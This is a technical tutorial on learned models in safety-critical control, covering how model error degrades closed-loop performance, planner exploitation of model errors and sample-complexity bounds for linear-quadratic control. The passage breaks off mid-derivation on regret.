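# Learned Models in Safety-Critical Control: Measuring, Predicting and Guaranteeing Performance, and Why Learning Needs So Many Interactions

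## What is a learned model in a control loop, and what counts as good performance?

In control engineering, a learned model is a rule, fitted to data, that predicts what a physical system will do next from its present state and the control input. Engineers use such models for robots, cars, aircraft and industrial plant whose behaviour they can only partly derive from physics, such as a car tyre on a wet road or a robot arm carrying a load of unknown weight. The model's predictions always differ somewhat from what the system does. This difference is called the model error, and much of the research on learning-based control concerns how much it degrades performance and how much data it takes to reduce it.

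### The control loop

A car's cruise control has all the parts of a control loop. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the controller compares it with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. The car is the system being controlled. The system and controller form a closed loop because each throttle setting changes the speed, which then determines the next throttle setting. Friction, air drag and hills disturb the loop from outside. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) name changes in the slope of the road as the main disturbance.

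Feedback alone can make up for much of what a controller doesn't know about the system it controls. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a textbook companion page, describes a controller that sets fuel flow from the current speed error and the sum of that error over time. This controller brings the car to the target speed within about five seconds, even when the car's mass varies by a factor of three. A model matters more when the controller has to act ahead of an event, such as braking before a bend.

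In symbols, and with the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the system obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where k counts time steps. The state x holds the quantities that, together with later inputs and disturbances, determine what the system does from now on. For cruise control the speed will do; a drone needs position, orientation and velocities. The input u is whatever the controller sets, here the throttle, and the disturbance w is everything else that pushes on the system. The function f stands for the true dynamics, which nobody knows exactly. The controller, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy, is a second function, u(k) = π(x(k)). Often the sensors capture only part of the state, and the controller must then work from those partial measurements.

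A learned model approximates f. Suppose a model of a car assumes a mass of 1,200 kg, but the car is towing a trailer and their combined mass is 2,000 kg. With a net force of 2,400 newtons, the model predicts an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, while the true acceleration is 1.2. Over a half-second time step, the model predicts that the car's speed will increase by 1 metre per second, but it increases by 0.6, so the model error at that step is 0.4 metres per second.

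### What the algorithm learns, and from what data

The most direct method is to record the state, the input and the next state at every step, then choose the model coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Few engineers learn the whole model from data, though. They commonly start with a known part from physics and add a correction learned from data.

The records must also contain sufficiently varied movement, which control engineers call excitation. A recording of a car holding a constant speed on a flat road, however long, gives no information about the car's mass, because mass only affects the motion when the speed changes.

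An algorithm can learn a model, the policy itself, or just the settings of a conventional controller. The table summarizes Schoellig and colleagues' overview of the field.

| Method family | Learned object | Data | Closed-loop guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Coefficients of a linear or otherwise fixed-form model | Recorded inputs and states | Stability and constraint satisfaction, within known error bounds |
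| Neural network model | Network weights | Recorded inputs and states | Stability, from bounds on how sharply the network's output can change |
| Bayesian regression, Gaussian processes | A probability distribution over models | Recorded inputs and states | Constraint satisfaction with a stated probability |
| Direct data-driven control | A controller, or a table of past trajectories that replaces the model | Recorded trajectories with enough excitation | Stability, robustness, constraint satisfaction |
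| Model-free reinforcement learning | A policy, an estimate of the value of each action, or both | Very many interactions with a simulator or the system, or a fixed dataset | None of its own |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | A model, usually with a policy | As above, typically fewer interactions | Only through added safety components |
| Imitation learning | A policy that copies an expert | Examples of what a person or a slower controller did | Constraint satisfaction, if margins cover the copying error |
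| Bayesian optimisation | A few settings of a fixed controller | A few trials on the hardware | Whatever the controller's structure provides |

Broadly, the less a method assumes, the more data it needs. In one of the tutorial's examples, Bayesian optimisation tunes a single setting of a controller that balances a pole on a cart. It comes close to the best setting after five 30-second trials, or two and a half minutes of data. It needs so little data because an engineer had already supplied the rest of the controller. Model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, starts with hardly any such knowledge, and Schoellig and colleagues describe the variants best suited to control as "extremely data hungry".

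Wrong assumptions can also make a model's predictions worse. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is normally larger where there is no data. When Schoellig and colleagues fitted one to a stretch of bumpy terrain with unsuitable settings, its predictions were biased and overconfident.

### Three ways to state performance

Engineers most often measure a controller's performance by its long-run average cost per step. The cost might be the squared speed error plus a small penalty for fuel use. For linear systems, the standard measure is the expected average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set how much deviations in the state x matter relative to the control effort u.

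An average reveals little about rare events, so a second measure is the probability of breaching a safety constraint, which is a limit on states or inputs such as a lane edge or a maximum temperature. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) express this as a requirement that the constraint hold with probability at least p at each time step. The probability of a breach depends heavily on the period considered. If the steps are independent, a controller that respects its limit with probability 99.9% at each step will complete a 1,000-step trial without a breach only about 37% of the time.

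A hard constraint, the strictest kind, must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. The guarantee no longer applies if a disturbance falls outside that range, such as a gust stronger than the strongest one allowed for. Brunke and colleagues also describe soft constraints, where a violation only adds a penalty to the controller's objective, so safety is in effect judged on average again.

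A controller can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Schoellig and colleagues simulate a car that must reach a target on hilly ground without exceeding a speed of 0.6 (in the simulation's units). The controller uses model predictive control, which means that at each step it plans ahead with the learned model, applies the first input of the plan, then plans again. It keeps the predicted speed below the limit by a margin of β standard deviations of the model's own uncertainty. With β = 0, the average cost is low but the car breaks the speed limit. With β = 2, the breaches diminish but the cost rises, because the car drives more slowly than it would need to if the model were exact. Even then there is no worst-case guarantee. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a speed planned right at the tightened limit still has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the true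 limit. More data from a stretch of ground that the model had not covered lowered the cost at β = 2 with no breaches, so a better model recovered some of the performance lost to the safety margin.

### Counting experience, and the learning curve

An interaction is one step of acting on the real system and observing the result. A trial is a complete run of the task, so a 30-second trial at ten steps a second contains 300 interactions. The distinction matters when comparing published figures, because "a hundred samples" may mean ten seconds of driving or a hundred separate drives.

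Excess cost measures how much worse a controller does than the best controller for the true system. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as J(K_D, θ) − J(K_θ, θ), where J is the average cost, θ the true system, K_D the controller derived from the data and K_θ the one an engineer would design if θ were known. This measures only the finished controller, whereas regret adds up the excess cost over the whole period of learning. If a controller's cost is 2 units per step above the optimum for 100 steps and equal to the optimum thereafter, its final excess cost is zero and its regret is 200. If the learning takes place on a machine in service, those 200 units are incurred in real operation.

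Sample complexity is the number of interactions or trials needed to reach a stated performance with a stated confidence. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it in terms of model accuracy, as the smallest amount of data after which the error exceeds a tolerance ε with probability at most δ, for every system in a given class. The definition requires this for a whole class because an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same model would look perfect on a single system that happened to match it.

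A simple example is a system with one unknown number a, in which x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k) and w is random noise of variance 1. For long records, the error in the estimate of a is roughly normal, with variance (1 − a²)/T after T steps. If a is 0.9, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 290 steps, and estimating it to within 0.025 takes about 1,170. The data requirement for a controller can be defined the same way, as the number of steps needed to bring its excess cost below a given level with a given confidence.

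A learning curve plots performance against the number of interactions. Its left end shows what prior knowledge alone achieves, which may be nothing useful for an unstable system. The ceiling is the performance of the best controller that could be designed with exact knowledge of f. This is still short of perfect performance, because hills and gusts remain unpredictable even with a perfect model. The distance between the curve and the ceiling at any point is the excess cost, and when the curve records the controller actually in use, the area between them is the regret. The slope shows how fast data improve performance. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Tsiamis and colleagues report that the excess cost shrinks at least about as fast as one over the number of samples, so ten times the data leave roughly a tenth of it or less. This holds only after an initial burn-in time, during which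 the controller may fail to stabilise the system at all.

Real learning curves depart from the smooth textbook shape. On flat ground, where the simulated car is a linear system, the theory requires at least 51 data points. Schoellig and colleagues found that a data-driven predictive controller could not compute a plan with far fewer. With 51, it matched a controller that used the exact model, and further data brought no improvement. On bumpy ground with noisy sensors, it needed more data and some error remained, because the method assumes a linear system and the bumps made the car's behavior nonlinear. Such a curve levels off below the ceiling, and more data of the same kind will not raise it. In reinforcement learning, the curve can also fall for a while, partly because the algorithm deliberately tries random actions.

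A learning curve holds only for the conditions that produced its data. If the controller now meets different conditions, this is a distribution shift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how a racing drone trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it.

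### Why safety-critical systems are different, and an old problem

In the tutorial's pole-balancing task, an attempt ends when the cart runs off its track, and the algorithm begins another. A failure in an aircraft or a chemical reactor can injure people or destroy the machine, and no one can return the system to its starting state at will. Data are also scarce, because each interaction takes real time on expensive equipment and safety constraints often forbid the varied movements that would be most informative. Since failures during learning can be this serious, the guarantee has to cover the learning period as well as the finished controller. Engineers therefore add safeguards such as safety filters, which alter a proposed input when it could lead the system to violate a constraint.

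Control engineers have worked on this since the 1950s under the name adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own parameters during operation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the motive to autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which fly in such varied conditions that no single fixed setting suits them all. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted each parameter in the direction that reduced the tracking error. Engineers soon found that it could make the loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error.

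In 1967 an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller crashed. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might have interacted to make the aircraft unstable. It also describes how hard lessons about trading stability against performance led the field towards adaptive controllers with provable stability.

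By 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum had described a conflict in controlling an uncertain system. The controller has to probe the system enough to get the information it needs to improve, but cautiously enough to keep the system stable and control it well. Feldbaum called finding this balance dual control. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that machine learning has the same two aims, usually called exploration and exploitation.

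## How does an error in the model become a loss of performance?

A controller's model stays somewhat wrong however much the controller probes the system. The same model error can reduce one control loop's performance by a percent or two and make another loop unstable. The effect depends on how far ahead the controller predicts, how extensively it searches for a good plan, whether it stays in conditions the data cover, and how close the loop already is to instability.

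### Errors grow along a prediction

To look ten steps ahead with a one-step model, a controller uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a learned model for flying quadrotors, explains why the errors compound. From the second step on, the model starts from a state that differs from the aircraft's true state, so each prediction contains a new error plus the earlier errors as transformed by the dynamics.

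Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can push two nearby states apart, and ε the largest one-step model error. The gap after the next step is at most L times the present gap plus ε. Starting from zero, *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that after k steps the gap is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the gap after 20 steps is at most 0.2. With L = 1.2 it can reach 1.87, and with L = 0.8 it never exceeds 0.05. Values of L above 1 are normal when a robot handles objects, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026). The paper studies models that predict the state many steps ahead in a single jump. Such a model has no chain of predictions to amplify its errors, but longer jumps make the function harder to learn.

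Replanning from fresh measurements also interrupts the growth of prediction errors. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests this with a latent world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. When the planner received only the first observation and relied on predictions after that, it succeeded in 23% of episodes when planning five steps ahead and 36% when planning thirty. Replanning after every step from a new observation raised these rates to 30% and 52%. The longer horizon did better in both cases despite larger prediction errors, so shortening the horizon to reduce error can also reduce success.

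A planner that stops early must estimate the reward beyond its last step, and that estimate has its own errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) therefore uses long predictions and cuts them off only where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much a model's prediction errors can affect its estimate of performance. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 for reinforcement learning, where the aim is usually to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

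Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model's expected reward is off by at most ε_R, and that its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε_T, added up over all possible next states. Let V be the expected discounted reward of a fixed policy on the true system, and V̂ the value that the model predicts. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma is

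|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared because it enters the bound twice. At each step, the model can put up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong states. Each such error can affect all the remaining reward, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), and there are effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps at which it can occur.

The factor multiplying ε_T is 45 for γ = 0.9 and 4,950 for γ = 0.99, which is 110 times larger. Part of this increase occurs because the maximum value also rises, from 10 to 100. But even as a share of the maximum value, the possible error with ε_T = 0.01 rises from 4.5% to 49.5%. At γ = 0.999, the formula allows an error about five times the maximum value, so it no longer provides a useful limit.

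Lobel and Parr found the reason. The usual proof adds a full ε_T of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long horizon this comes to more than all the probability there is. They instead followed the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of its size at each step. Their bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

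For ε_T = 0.01 and no reward error, the lemma's bound is 4.3% of the maximum at γ = 0.9, 33% at 0.99 and 83% at 0.999. No smaller bound is possible in general. In the worst case, the true system stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model includes a small chance at every step of falling into a state with reward 0. Few real models err so consistently in one direction, so the bound is a poor forecast of the actual loss.

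The bound also covers only a policy fixed in advance. If a designer picks the policy that scores best in the model, its performance can fall short of the truly best policy's by twice the bound, because the model may score the best policy too low and the chosen one too high.

### The optimiser finds the model's mistakes

A planner that chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to favour plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose it compares 100 plans that all have a true cost of 10, and the predictions contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 6.1. These predictions are too low, but performance doesn't suffer because all the plans are equally good. When the plans differ, the planner may pass over a good plan for a worse one with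 a larger error in its favour. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the predicted cost of every candidate plan is within g of its true cost, the true cost of the chosen plan is at most 2g above that of the best one. Underestimating a bad plan's cost can make the planner choose it, and overestimating the best plan's cost can make the planner miss it. The paper's inequality includes terms for both errors, so its claim that only underestimates do harm, because a planner avoids any plan with a high predicted cost, is slightly too strong.

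Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly in *CriticJEPA*, using a simulated robot in a maze that they could reset to exactly the same state before executing each plan. Their planner started from random actions and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. Over the first 10 adjustments, the distance actually achieved fell from 25.3 to 23.0 (in the model's internal units). After 90 it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, and the gap between the two had grown from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the later search had therefore lowered the predicted distance without bringing the robot closer to the goal.

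Liu and colleagues then had the model rank eight plans from the same starting state. It picked the best plan 12.0% of the time when the plans came from the long search, about the same as chance (12.5%), and 27% of the time when they were action sequences recorded in the training data. So the model could still rank ordinary plans better than chance, but not plans that an optimiser had tuned against it. When a second network, trained on the recorded movements, proposed 100 plans and the model only chose among them, the achieved distance fell to 20.2, lower than the search reached at any stage they checked.

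In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a simulated robot arm came to rely on grasps that missed the cube, because the model wrongly predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better search could not fix this, but collecting the planner's failures and retraining both the model and the planner made such grasps much rarer and raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%. With a different world model, the same method raised success from 66.6% to 84.8%. The paper does not establish when the planner will start exploiting model errors again.

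Some possibility of exploitation seems unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that when the available policies include a continuous range in every direction, a model that distinguishes between policies at all is either exploitable or ranks every pair correctly. The theorem doesn't show that an optimiser will find a misranked pair or that the difference between the two policies will be large. Under a looser definition with a tolerance, the paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a planning horizon short enough to rule out exploitation.

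The experiments disagree about how common it is. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual reward on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and credits a short horizon and replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that follow gradients with planners that try random variations. All of them overestimated their reward by about 2 units at a ten-step horizon and about 2.5 at thirty, with little difference between methods, so using gradients does not by itself explain the overestimation. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a more likely cause is long searches that start from random actions and have nothing to keep the plan near movements the model has seen.

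### A new controller goes where there are no data

Suppose the air drag on a car is 0.4v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second, and an engineer approximates it with the straight line 12v − 80, using data recorded between 10 and 20 metres per second. The line is within 10 newtons of the true drag throughout that range, but at 30 metres per second it gives 280 newtons when the true drag is 360. The test error on the recorded data would be low, but a controller that uses this model to find the most economical way to drive fast will underestimate the fuel needed.

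The improved controller thus creates its own distribution shift, because the old controller produced the data and the new one has to behave differently to improve on it. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) bounds the loss of performance using the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy visits when it runs in the model, rather than the largest error anywhere. A test on recorded data instead averages the error over the states and actions that the old controller visited. If the new controller visits the same conditions, each at most five times as often, the model's mean squared error under it is at most five times the measured one. If the new controller enters conditions that the data never covered, You et al. prove that the measured error puts no limit on the error there.

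A planner can fail more often where its model has little training data. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) divided a simulated block-pushing task by how often the block had been in each part of the workspace during data collection. The planner succeeded every time from well-covered starting positions but only 80% of the time from poorly covered ones, where the model's one-step predictions were also worse. Success did not measurably improve when they retrained the model with the rare positions over-represented, which repeats the few available examples without adding new information about those regions.

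Planners can also avoid the gap. In *Back on Track* (2026), the planner draws candidate actions from a distribution centred on an existing policy's action. The candidates vary enough for the planner to find a correction but stay close enough to the policy to keep the model near its training data. As a result, the planner cannot discover a much better way of doing the task.

### Small errors are cheap and large ones can destabilise the loop

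A system with a single unknown number shows how the size of an error matters. Let

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

with a = 1.2, random noise w of variance 1, and a cost of x² + u² per step. Without control the state grows by 20% a step. The engineer has an estimate â, treats it as exact and designs the best controller for it. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence.

The best controller has the form u = −Kx. To find K, solve the Riccati equation, which for this system is P = 1 + â²P/(1 + P). Multiplying out gives P² − â²P − 1 = 0, so

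P = (â² + √(â⁴ + 4))/2 and K = âP/(1 + P).

With noise of variance 1, P is also the average cost that the model predicts.

On the true system, the loop follows x(k+1) = (1.2 − K)x(k) + w(k). If 1.2 − K lies between −1 and 1, the variance of x settles at a value s that satisfies s = (1.2 − K)²s + 1. Since the average cost is (1 + K²)s, the true cost is

J = (1 + K²)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²).

For â = 1.1, P is 1.774 and K is 0.703, so 1.2 − K = 0.497 and J = 1.495/0.753 = 1.98. An exact model gives J = 1.95. The same calculation gives the other rows.

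| Estimate â | Gain K | Cost the model predicts | True cost | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (exact) | 0.794 | 1.95 | 1.95 | – |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 1.6% more |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 2.09 | 7.0% more |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 1.13 | 8.44 | 4.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.208 | 1.08 | 65.6 | 34 times |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 1.05 | grows without limit | unstable |
| 2.0 | 1.618 | 4.24 | 4.38 | 2.2 times |

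Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the excess cost by about four, because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. The best gain minimises J, so a small change d from that gain changes J by an amount proportional to d². The gain shifts roughly in proportion to the error in â, so the excess cost grows with the square of the model error. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, make this argument for linear systems in general and expect similar behaviour wherever the cost is a smooth function of the controller.

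When the model error is large, its square no longer describes the cost. As â falls towards 0.39, 1.2 − K approaches 1, so the denominator of J approaches zero and the actual cost grows without limit. Meanwhile the predicted cost falls from 1.95 to 1.05, so the prediction doesn't reveal the problem.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), Mania, Tu and Recht proved the quadratic rule for linear systems with any number of states. If the model's matrices are within ε of the true ones and ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². The constant grows as the best possible loop gets closer to instability. Sarah Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller, which allows for every system within the error range, and proved a bound proportional to ε. For small errors, certainty equivalence therefore has the better guarantee,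 and it also did better in Dean's experiments. For moderate errors, the robust design is safer, because certainty equivalence needs a much smaller ε to guarantee a stable loop.

Mania and colleagues' theorem applies only when ε is very small. In the scalar example, their general bound requires the error in a to be below 0.0005, yet the actual loop stays stable when a is underestimated by 0.8. The theorem establishes the shape of the curve, but its constants are much too conservative to predict where a particular loop will fail.

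Some loops have no margin for model error. Hardt and Recht describe a system that stores its last two inputs, with a cost equal to the squared difference between them. The best controller repeats the last input. If the actuator is 1% stronger than the model assumes, every repetition multiplies the stored value by 1.01, so it grows forever. Mania and colleagues' assumptions exclude this example because its cost has no penalty on control effort. Adding that penalty makes the loop somewhat more stable but reduces performance. When the controller has only partial measurements, a more precise sensor can make the loop more fragile.

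### A more accurate model can give a worse controller

The last row of the table shows that a model with better predictions can produce a worse controller. The estimate of 0.5 for a is off by 0.7 and the estimate of 2.0 is off by 0.8, so the model using 0.5 predicts the next state better from any given state. Yet its controller has nearly twice the control cost. Underestimating a makes the controller correct an unstable system too little, which does more harm here than the excessive correction caused by overestimating it.

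A model is trained to predict accurately, but the user wants good control, and a more accurate model does not always give better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward its controller earned. They found no clear relationship when they measured accuracy on test data spread over the whole range of states. They also took a good pole-balancing model and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make control as bad as possible without losing accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the accuracy slightly improved. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a model, but the test shows that high accuracy alone does not rule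 it out.

Hardt and Recht describe a bound, which they trace back to 1978, on the performance lost by using a wrong model. The bound depends only on the model's error in predicting how much reward the best policy would go on to collect from the next state, so mistakes that leave this prediction unchanged cause no loss.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests the idea in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the quantities that describe the state are irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could move error between relevant and irrelevant quantities. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation with success of only −0.25, against −0.84 for error in the relevant quantities. As in the scalar example, small relevant errors did not reduce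 success, but success fell sharply once they were large enough to put the agent in the wrong cell. The weakness is that the researchers knew which quantities were relevant because they had built the world. The paper reports a negative result for estimating relevance from a learned model.

Larger models show a similar but noisier pattern. Cheung and He continued to train a block-pushing model and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Further passes kept reducing the error, but across those 15 later versions its correlation with success was −0.010. Starts from poorly covered positions still failed more than a tenth of the time, so the flat bottom of the cost curve does not seem to explain the lack of correlation. Each evaluation could detect only differences of at least about 4 to 7 percentage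 points, so a small benefit may have gone unnoticed. You et al. likewise found that one-step error did not explain a 14-point spread in success between training runs.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) gives a sharper example from a simulated navigation task. Of three versions of a model, the one with the lowest one-step error performed worst on distant goals, reaching 12% of them, while the one with the highest error reached 54%. The comparison could not establish why, because it covered only three versions, which also differed in how much history they took in. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), concludes that the planner's objective was at fault and the model needed no improvement. Some performance loss that appears to come from model error may therefore come from a badly chosen objective.

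*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed remedies into families. One approach trains the model to predict future reward correctly and accepts errors in its other predictions. Lambert and colleagues had proposed giving more weight in training to data near the best trajectory. This helped on pole balancing when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

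## How many interactions does it take to learn a good controller?

Some model errors raise a controller's cost far more than others. The amount of data needed to learn a good controller therefore depends on how sensitive the cost is to each unknown property of the system and how much each trial reveals about that property. For linear systems with quadratic costs, a simple law combines these two factors.

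### Sensitivity divided by information

Take one unknown number θ and an estimate of it, θ̂. Near the true value, a controller designed for θ̂ has an excess cost of about ½H(θ̂ − θ)². Here H is the Hessian, the second derivative of the cost with respect to the estimate, and a large H means that small errors are expensive. The Fisher information I measures how sharply the probability of the recorded data changes with θ. If each trial supplies I units of it, a good estimator has an average squared error of about 1/(I·N) after N trials. Substituting this into the excess cost gives

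expected excess cost ≈ H/(2·I·N).

With several unknowns, H and I are matrices and the right-hand side becomes ½·Tr(H·I⁻¹)/N. This is a sum of terms like the one above, one for each independent combination of unknowns. A combination that is hard to estimate from the data adds little to the sum if the cost hardly depends on it.

In their 2026 paper on fragility, Lee and colleagues proved that no algorithm that turns recorded data into a fixed linear controller can do much better than certainty equivalence, which treats the fitted model as exact. For any such algorithm, every small neighbourhood of the true system contains a system on which the expected excess cost is at least ¼·Tr(H·I⁻¹)/N, once N is large enough. The excess cost of certainty equivalence approaches ½·Tr(H·I⁻¹)/N as data accumulate. The paper therefore calls certainty equivalence asymptotically optimal, although the lower bound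 does not rule out an algorithm with half the excess cost.

The law gives a specific number of steps for the scalar system from the previous section, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k) with a = 1.2. If a is unknown but the effect of the input is known, H is 6.0. The average information each step gives about a equals the average of x², because a multiplies x and the noise has variance 1. Under a nearly optimal controller that average is 1.2, so the excess cost after N steps is about 2.5/N. The best possible cost is 1.95, so it takes about 130 steps to come within 1% of the optimum and about 1,300 to come within 0.1%. With the constant ¼, the theoretical minimum for 1% is about 64 steps.

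These figures are averages over many runs of the learning process. The estimate of a is roughly normally distributed, so after 130 steps the excess cost is above 1% in about a third of runs and above 3.8% in one in twenty. Keeping it within 1% in 95% of runs takes about 500 steps.

*The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) had proved a similar lower bound for systems whose full state is measured. If larger systems are no more sensitive and no harder to excite than small ones, the bound grows with the number of states times the number of inputs, which is 48 for a drone with 12 states and 4 inputs. But many larger systems are more sensitive or harder to excite, and for them the bound can grow much faster.

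### Learning first and controlling afterwards

The law describes what happens when data are abundant. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out what a limited number of experiments can guarantee. They consider a system x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k) with n states and p inputs, where the matrices A and B are unknown. Their method, Coarse-ID control, has three steps:

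1. Run N experiments, each starting from rest and driven by random inputs, and fit A and B by least squares.
2. Bound the distance between the fitted matrices and the true ones.
3. Design a controller that stabilises every system within those bounds, and among such controllers choose the one with the lowest guaranteed cost.

For the second step they prove that if N is at least 8(n + p) + 16·log(4/δ), then with probability 1 − δ

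‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ (16σ_w/σ_u)·√((n + 2p)·log(36/δ)/N),

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and of the inputs. The bound for A has the same form, with σ_u replaced by √λ. The number λ measures how far the inputs and the noise together move the state in the direction that is hardest to move. It puts a figure on excitation: the larger λ is, the tighter the bound on A. Because the noise acts on every state, λ never falls below σ_w², so the experiments reveal A even where the inputs hardly move the system.

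The constants are too large for practical use. For a system with three states and three inputs, and with noise and inputs of equal size, guaranteeing an error in B below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million experiments. The number is this large partly because the proof uses only the last step of each experiment, which keeps the samples independent. In their simulations, Dean and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. They simulated new data from the fitted model, fitted a second model to those data, and recorded how far the two models differed. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the error bound. With enough data, this bound was about twice the true error.

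The guarantee for the finished controller is

(Ĵ − J*)/J* ≤ C·√((n + p)·log(1/δ)/N),

where Ĵ is its cost and J* is the best possible cost. The factor C is larger when the system is harder to excite, and also when even the best closed loop amplifies disturbances. These two difficulties pull in opposite directions. A heavily damped system is easy to control but hard to estimate, because it barely responds to the test inputs, whereas an unstable one responds strongly and is hard to control.

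Dean and colleagues tested the method on a slightly unstable system with three weakly connected states and a heavy penalty on control effort. They repeated the learning process 100 times, and after 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence stabilised the system in only about 80 of the repetitions. Control effort is penalised so heavily that even the best controller lets disturbances shrink by only 3 to 4% a step, which leaves little room for error. Certainty equivalence also failed without warning, whereas the robust method signals that it has no solution if the uncertainty is too large.

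The guaranteed excess cost is proportional to the model error, which shrinks as 1/√N. For certainty equivalence, Mania and colleagues' bound is proportional to the square of the error and so shrinks as 1/N. A hundred times the data therefore reduces the guaranteed excess cost by a factor of 100 rather than 10. This faster rate applies only once the model is accurate enough to produce a controller that reliably stabilises the system, and the 20 failures in Dean and colleagues' simulation occurred before that point.

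### Learning while controlling

A machine that learns in service has no separate experimental phase, so the relevant measure is regret, the excess cost added up over the whole period. The controller faces Feldbaum's dual control problem, in which it has to probe the system to learn about it, but probing makes control worse. In principle, the best compromise can be found by treating the controller's current knowledge as part of the state and planning how that knowledge will change, but the computation is impractical for all but very small problems. For linear systems, however, a simple calculation shows how fast the regret must grow.

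Suppose that the effect of the input is now unknown too, so that x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), with true values a = 1.2 and b = 1. If the controller always applies u = −Kx, the loop follows

x(k+1) = (a − bK)·x(k) + w(k),

and the record reveals only the combination a − bK. With the best gain, K = 0.794, this is 0.406. A system with a = 1.279 and b = 1.1 would produce the same record, however long, yet its best gain is 0.817. Good control has removed the excitation needed to improve it further.

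The remedy is to add a small random probe η to the input. The loop becomes x(k+1) = (a − bK)·x(k) + b·η(k) + w(k), and the response to η reveals b. At each step, a probe with variance σ² gives σ² units of information about b and adds pσ² to the cost, where p = 2.95 for this system. Uncertainty about b adds q/I to the cost of each step, where I is the information gathered so far and q = 0.256.

Let the variance of the probe shrink as c/√t, where t is the current step. After t steps the controller has gathered about 2c√t units of information. The excess cost at step t is then about

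p·c/√t + q/(2c·√t).

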